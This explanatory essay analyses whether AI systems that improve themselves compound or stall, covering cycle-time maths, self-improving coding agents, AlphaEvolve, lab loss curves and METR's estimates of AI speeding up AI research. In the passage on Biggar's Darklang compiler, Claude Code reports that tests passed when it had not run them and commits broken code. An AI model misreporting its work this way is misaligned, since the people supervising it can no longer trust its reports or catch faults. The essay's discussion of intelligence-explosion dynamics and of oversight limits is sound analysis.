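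### Cycle time

None of these classifications accounts for how long each round lasts. Many mathematical models of self-improvement treat progress as continuous, and in some of them capability becomes infinite in a finite time. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that this is much harder to achieve if improvements arrive in separate rounds.

If each round produces a finite gain, the total after any finite number of rounds is finite, no matter how quickly the gains grow. The total can become infinite in a finite time only if infinitely many rounds fit into that time, so the cycle times have to shrink towards zero fast enough that their sum is finite. In the table, A is the system's capability, and the cycle times are for the nth round.

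| Cycle time | Change in each round | Infinite in finite time? |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | Adds A² | No |
| 1/n | Multiplies A by 2^A | No |
| 1/n^1.01 | Adds 1/n | Yes |
| 1/2^n | Adds 1 | Yes |

The second and third rows show how much depends on cycle time. In the second row, A grows extremely fast, but the cycle times (1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on) have an infinite sum. In the third row, the gains are small and shrinking, but infinitely many rounds take only about 100 times as long as the first round.

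The imaginary compiler that cut its own running time by a fifth in every round would meet Ord's condition. Its rounds would take 100 seconds, 80, 64 and so on, for a total of 500 seconds, after which it would be infinitely fast. No real compiler could do this, since it would at least need time to read S.

An optimizer that searches until a time limit can't shrink the cycle towards zero either. If the limit is 60 seconds, the search takes 60 seconds however fast the compiler becomes. The same limit makes feedback possible, because a faster compiler can search more in that time.

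Ord thinks almost any real loop has a minimum cycle time. Some cycles are very short, as when an AI model repeatedly redesigns its scaffold, the ordinary software that gives it tools and organizes its work. But he expects such a loop to run out of improvements quickly if the model itself stays the same. Once a loop reaches its minimum cycle time, a fixed percentage gain per round produces exponential growth, which could still be very fast. If AI systems merely made research ten times as fast, a year would bring a decade of progress.

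### Four questions to ask of a loop

These cases suggest four questions, each of which can rule out a loop that has passed the ones before it.

1. **Does the gain reach the ability to improve?** An ordinary compiler's does not.
2. **Can the gain be repeated?** Adding rules that reject bad candidates made Souper better at finding improvements, but adding the same rules again would do nothing. Somebody has to think of new ones.
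3. **Is k at least 1?** EURISKO improved its own heuristics repeatedly, but each improvement led to too few others. A single measurement of k can mislead, because it may fall as the easy improvements run out or rise after a discovery. Ord warns that, for the same reason, measurements over a limited period can't settle whether growth will eventually become explosive.
4. **How long is a cycle?** If a loop gains 0.005 percent in each round and a round takes a year, it needs nearly 14,000 years to double. If a round takes a second, it doubles in less than four hours.

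## Whether AI systems that improve their own software stall in the same way

Some AI systems rewrite only the scaffold around a language model and leave the model unchanged. An early example is the Self-Taught Optimizer, which Eric Zelikman and colleagues described in 2023. Its scaffold was a short program called an improver. The improver took another program and a way to score it, prompted the language model GPT-4 for several better versions, and returned the highest-scoring one. The researchers then gave the improver its own code to improve and scored each new improver by how well it improved programs for other tasks.

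This differs from self-compilation in what goes in at each round:

```
compiler:     stage n+1     =  run(stage n, S)
optimizer:    improver n+1  =  run(improver n, improver n)
```

Because the improver starts from its own latest version instead of a fixed S, its changes can accumulate, and a better improver may find changes that its predecessor would have missed. On a test problem of finding a hidden rule in noisy data, the average score rose over a handful of rounds with GPT-4 but fell with the weaker GPT-3.5. Both models started with the same program, so whether the score rose or fell depended on the model.

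### Eighty rounds with the same model

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues presented in 2025, ran for much longer. It began with a simple coding agent, a program that lets a language model read files, run commands and edit code. In each round an agent edited its own code, and the researchers tested the new version on SWE-bench, a set of real bug reports from open-source projects. They kept every version that still worked, even mediocre ones, so that later rounds could start from any of them. After 80 rounds the best agent solved 50 percent of the test problems, up from 20 percent for the first. The language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stayed the same throughout. The agents' changes to their code included better tools for viewing and editing files, and a step that generated several solutions and chose among them.

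The researchers also ran a version in which the agents could change but the program that modified them stayed fixed. That version reached about 39 percent, so roughly 11 of the 30 points gained depended on the modifier improving. If we treat this as Yudkowsky's series, where feedback multiplies a gain by 1/(1 - k), the feedback factor k is about 0.37. This is a crude estimate from very few runs, and a test score that can't exceed 100 percent will eventually flatten however well the loop works. Still, 0.37 is far above the 0.01 or 0.02 estimated for Souper and well below 1.

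A third version kept only the latest agent and reached about 23 percent. Building only on the newest version, as a compiler project does, would have stalled progress almost immediately, because many useful changes came from agents that had looked unpromising. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, published later in 2025, chose agents to modify by the scores of their descendants, because an agent's own score was a poor guide to how well its descendants would do. *Hyperagents* (2026) made the procedure for modifying agents part of the program that the agents could edit. Some of the improvements, such as keeping a memory of earlier attempts, carried over to other kinds of task.

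A frozen model is like M(S) in that, apart from random variation, it responds to a given prompt the same way in round 80 as in round 1. But a better compiler executable can only apply M(S) sooner, whereas a scaffold chooses what to ask the model, how often, and which answers to keep. Improving the scaffold can therefore make the system better at finding the next improvement, which meets the condition in the first of the four questions.

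The model still limits what the scaffold can find. Once the model proposes nothing that raises the score, however the scaffold prompts it, the loop has reached something like a fixed point. When Zhang and colleagues moved their finished agent to the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5 percent of the problems without any further rounds. That gain of nearly ten points came from a new model, which the loop had no way to produce.

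### One percent off a training run

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, went a little further by speeding up the training of its own underlying model. It uses Gemini, Google's language model, to propose changes to a program, tests the results automatically, and picks the best for further changes. AlphaEvolve improved a kernel, a small routine for AI chips, that multiplied matrices during Gemini's training. By finding a better way to divide the matrices into blocks, it made the kernel 23 percent faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1 percent.

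Running 1.23 times as fast cuts the kernel's own time by about 19 percent, so the kernel must have taken up only about 5 percent of the training run.

Suppose a training run used to take 100 days and now takes 99. If the developers train the same model as before, they get it a day sooner. Every later run is also 1 percent shorter, but the saving doesn't grow, and the model is no better at finding kernels. This is a one-time gain, much like a compiler's after stage 2.

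They could instead spend the extra day on more training. By a scaling law that Jared Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020, a language model's prediction error falls roughly as the 0.05 power of the computation used to train it, so 1 percent more training would cut the error by about 0.05 percent. This would close the loop, but such a small improvement is very unlikely to help AlphaEvolve find its next kernel, so k is close to zero for this route.

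The time saved for Google's engineers probably matters more. AlphaEvolve did in days what had taken them months, freeing them to research better models. Google DeepMind called the gains moderate and said each round of improvement takes months.

### AI as a compiler writer

AI can also write a better S, which self-compilation does not do. *Magellan* (2026) used AlphaEvolve to write new decision rules for LLVM, including rules for when to inline a function. The new inlining rules beat hand-written ones that compiler engineers had tuned for many years, on both program size and speed. A short new rule for deciding which values to keep in registers matched a complicated human-written one.

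Each accepted rule moves LLVM to a new fixed point, as Souper's suggestions did, and a language model can keep proposing rules without a person to turn them into code. But LLVM's improvements, such as better inlining in ordinary programs, hardly speed up the model, because it spends most of its running time on matrix arithmetic in specialized kernels. AlphaEvolve came closer to speeding up its own models when it edited code that Google's compiler for AI chips had already optimized, and made one important kernel about 32 percent faster.

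An AI that writes a whole compiler also doesn't improve its own software by doing so. In *I wrote a full optimizing compiler in a week with AI*, Biggar describes having Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, write a compiler for his language Darklang. After two weeks the project had 74,480 lines, about half of them in the compiler itself and most of the rest in tests. Biggar, who has a doctorate in compiler design, thought it would have taken him two years. On the benchmarks the compiler could run, its programs executed 3.89 times as many instructions as Rust's, compared with 3.31 times as many for the mature OCaml compiler's.

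The Darklang compiler is written in F# and was still too buggy to rewrite in Darklang. Even if it could compile itself, a faster compiler would not make Claude any cleverer. But the compiler's speed did affect how fast Claude worked, through the time it took to run the tests. At first, 100 tests ran in under a second. As the project grew, the test suite came to take five minutes, and Claude's progress nearly stopped. Several times Biggar had to find tenfold speedups. Claude often located the problem, and Biggar steered it to the solution. He still considered 45 seconds too slow.

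Biggar also tried to leave Claude running in loops, such as "add each missing optimization and measure the result". These went well until Claude met a larger problem, changed its plan to deal with it, and never returned to the loop. It also reported that tests had passed when it had not run them, and committed broken code as a result. Each round of a loop needs a dependable check, and Biggar had to do part of the checking himself. Newer models may need less supervision, but his experience shows that a loop can stall before it runs out of improvements.

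### OpenAI's loss curve

A loop that produces better models could pass on much more of its gain, because the model from one round can work on the next. Companies train a language model in two main stages. *Pretraining* teaches it to predict text, and *reinforcement learning* then rewards it for completing tasks. The usual measure of the first stage is pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that this is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each word or fragment that actually came next. A loss of 0.91 means the model typically gave the right continuation a probability of about 40 percent, and a loss of 0.76 means about 47 percent.

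Companies rarely publish the loss of their leading models, but OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, did so in November 2026 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki thought a similar rush of advances in pretraining itself was conceivable as soon as 2027, which would give AI systems the kind of feedback that a compiler lacks. He hoped that companies would adopt common limits based on loss and not cross them until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

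METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's released models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Going from 0.91 to 0.76 would have taken nearly seven years at the old rate but takes less than one at the new rate.

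A loop with a large k could cause such a bend, but so could a single burst of human work. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues for the second explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Greg Brockman, its president, described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the research it had stored up, and then used computing power it couldn't use before. About five or six months separated Spud from the later model GPT-6.2 Astra, long enough for another large training run, which outsiders usually estimate takes three to four months. gw does not claim to know that this happened, only that any other explanation would have to be more convincing.

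The earlier part of the curve fits this account. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and then dropped sharply. A team that had been stuck and then got unstuck would produce this pattern. If a compounding loop had caused the drop, we might expect the curve to steepen gradually first.

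The curve itself may also be unreliable. OpenAI changed how it divides text into fragments between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may affect the comparison, and it measured the losses on a small sample of its own code. Toby Ord suspected that the shape was an artifact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it. Raschka wanted to see the same losses plotted against training computation. Without that plot, a reader can't tell how much of the fall came from larger training runs and how much from better methods.

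The curve shows that the pace changed but doesn't give a value for k. Two straight lines can show only one change of pace, whereas a compounding loop would keep changing it.

### Better models with the same loss

Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he published Anthropic's own loss curve and pointed out that loss does not account for reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary, lists examples from the post. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

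| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o, although their losses were almost the same. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet also had similar losses, but scored 130, 133 and 140.

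Gains made after pretraining suggest how much a system could improve while its underlying model stays frozen. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured these gains in models that anyone can download. Among those trained to reason, capability at a given pretraining loss rose 52 percent as fast as capability among the best of them, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 35 to 75 percent. Changing the scaffold alone should produce smaller gains, because the researchers behind these models could retrain them after pretraining, which the Darwin Gödel Machine could not do. Pretraining was also improving during the period measured, so the trend doesn't show how long progress would last if pretraining stopped.

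Anthropic's curve ends with three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, the November model had a much lower loss than its predecessors and scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic had released. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train, less than outsiders often assumed. Smaller runs finish sooner on the same hardware, so the cycle is shorter. But the curve doesn't separate the work of Anthropic's AI from the work of its researchers, so it leaves k as uncertain as OpenAI's curve does. Kaplan proposed that companies also measure how much AI speeds up AI research, which would be closer to a measurement of k.

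### Twice the pace at Anthropic

METR had already tried to measure that at Anthropic, where its staff spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 examining internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's capability scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

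If those figures are taken at face value, AI's help accounts for 0.72 of the present pace of 1.9, or about 38 percent of Anthropic's progress. That is much more than a faster compiler has ever contributed to its authors' progress.

The evidence is hard to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when it included models from other companies. People were also still essential. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself, though researchers saw signs that it might soon.

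Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, makes the strongest case that these gains will compound. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons backwards from a doubling of overall progress to how much faster the researchers must be working:

```
overall progress                              2 times as fast
progress in algorithms                        2 to 3 times
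research labour                               4 to 9 times
research labour, now that ideas are harder    about 10 times
```

Algorithms have to improve by more than the total because computing power is still growing at its old rate. Labour then has to rise by the square of that, assuming that labour and computing power for experiments matter equally. The last step allows for the easier ideas being used up faster. Anthropic's staff estimate their own speedup at about 12 times, which is surprisingly close to this result. But such self-reports can be badly wrong. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them 20 percent faster when it had slowed them by 19 percent.

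If better models speed up researchers further, the pace should keep rising. Cotra notes that a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) stresses that METR found no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent this, but adds that Anthropic had redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

### Whether the acceleration feeds itself

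A formula in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows what the disagreement turns on. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, and suppose that AI does the research on a fixed supply of computers, so that doubling A doubles the research labour. Then

```
dA/dt  =  c × A^(1 + λ - β)
```

Here λ measures how much extra labour helps, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Each doubling of A multiplies the percentage growth rate by 2^(λ - β). Cotra's assumption about labour corresponds to a λ of about 0.5. With that λ, if β is 0.3, each doubling raises the growth rate by about 15 percent, so growth accelerates. If β is 0.7, each doubling lowers the growth rate by about 13 percent, so progress continues but slows in percentage terms. Nobody has published a reliable value of β for these companies' work.

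Past progress is a doubtful guide to whether AI systems that improve their own software will stall. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that many earlier improvements in pretraining help more when a model uses more computation. They arrived while computing power was growing quickly, so AI systems that improve only their software might find fewer of them. Forethought thinks the same fact could support either side, depending on one's other assumptions. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Like a compiler's profiles, data brings in information from outside. AI can help filter and produce data, but the returns to that work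 may diminish at a different rate from the returns to inventing algorithms.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread opened in 2024, raises a more direct objection to the case for compounding. OpenAI's pace of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced models that reason at length before answering, and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. If AI assistance had caused a second acceleration on top of the first, the most advanced models should now be improving four times as fast as they originally did. Instead, each company sped up once, at a different date, and Anthropic may have been late to large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, also linked the earlier acceleration to reasoning models. It found the acceleration in three of four measures of capability, but not in the fourth,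 which limited models to five attempts and no outside tools.

Nostalgebraist's explanation fits the public scores at least as well as METR's, and METR itself thought causes other than AI had probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. METR's view that AI now sustains most of the acceleration rests on evidence that outsiders can't see, so the view deserves some weight, but the 80 percent figure shouldn't be treated as a measurement.

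The next year or two of scores should be better evidence of how strong the feedback is than the doubling is. If AI gave researchers a single tenfold speedup that never grew, the pace would drift back towards its old level as ideas became harder to find. If the pace stayed at double, AI's help would be growing just fast enough to make up for the harder ideas. The gains would be compounding in the way Cotra describes only if the pace kept rising and neither faster growth in computing power nor another new training method explained the rise.
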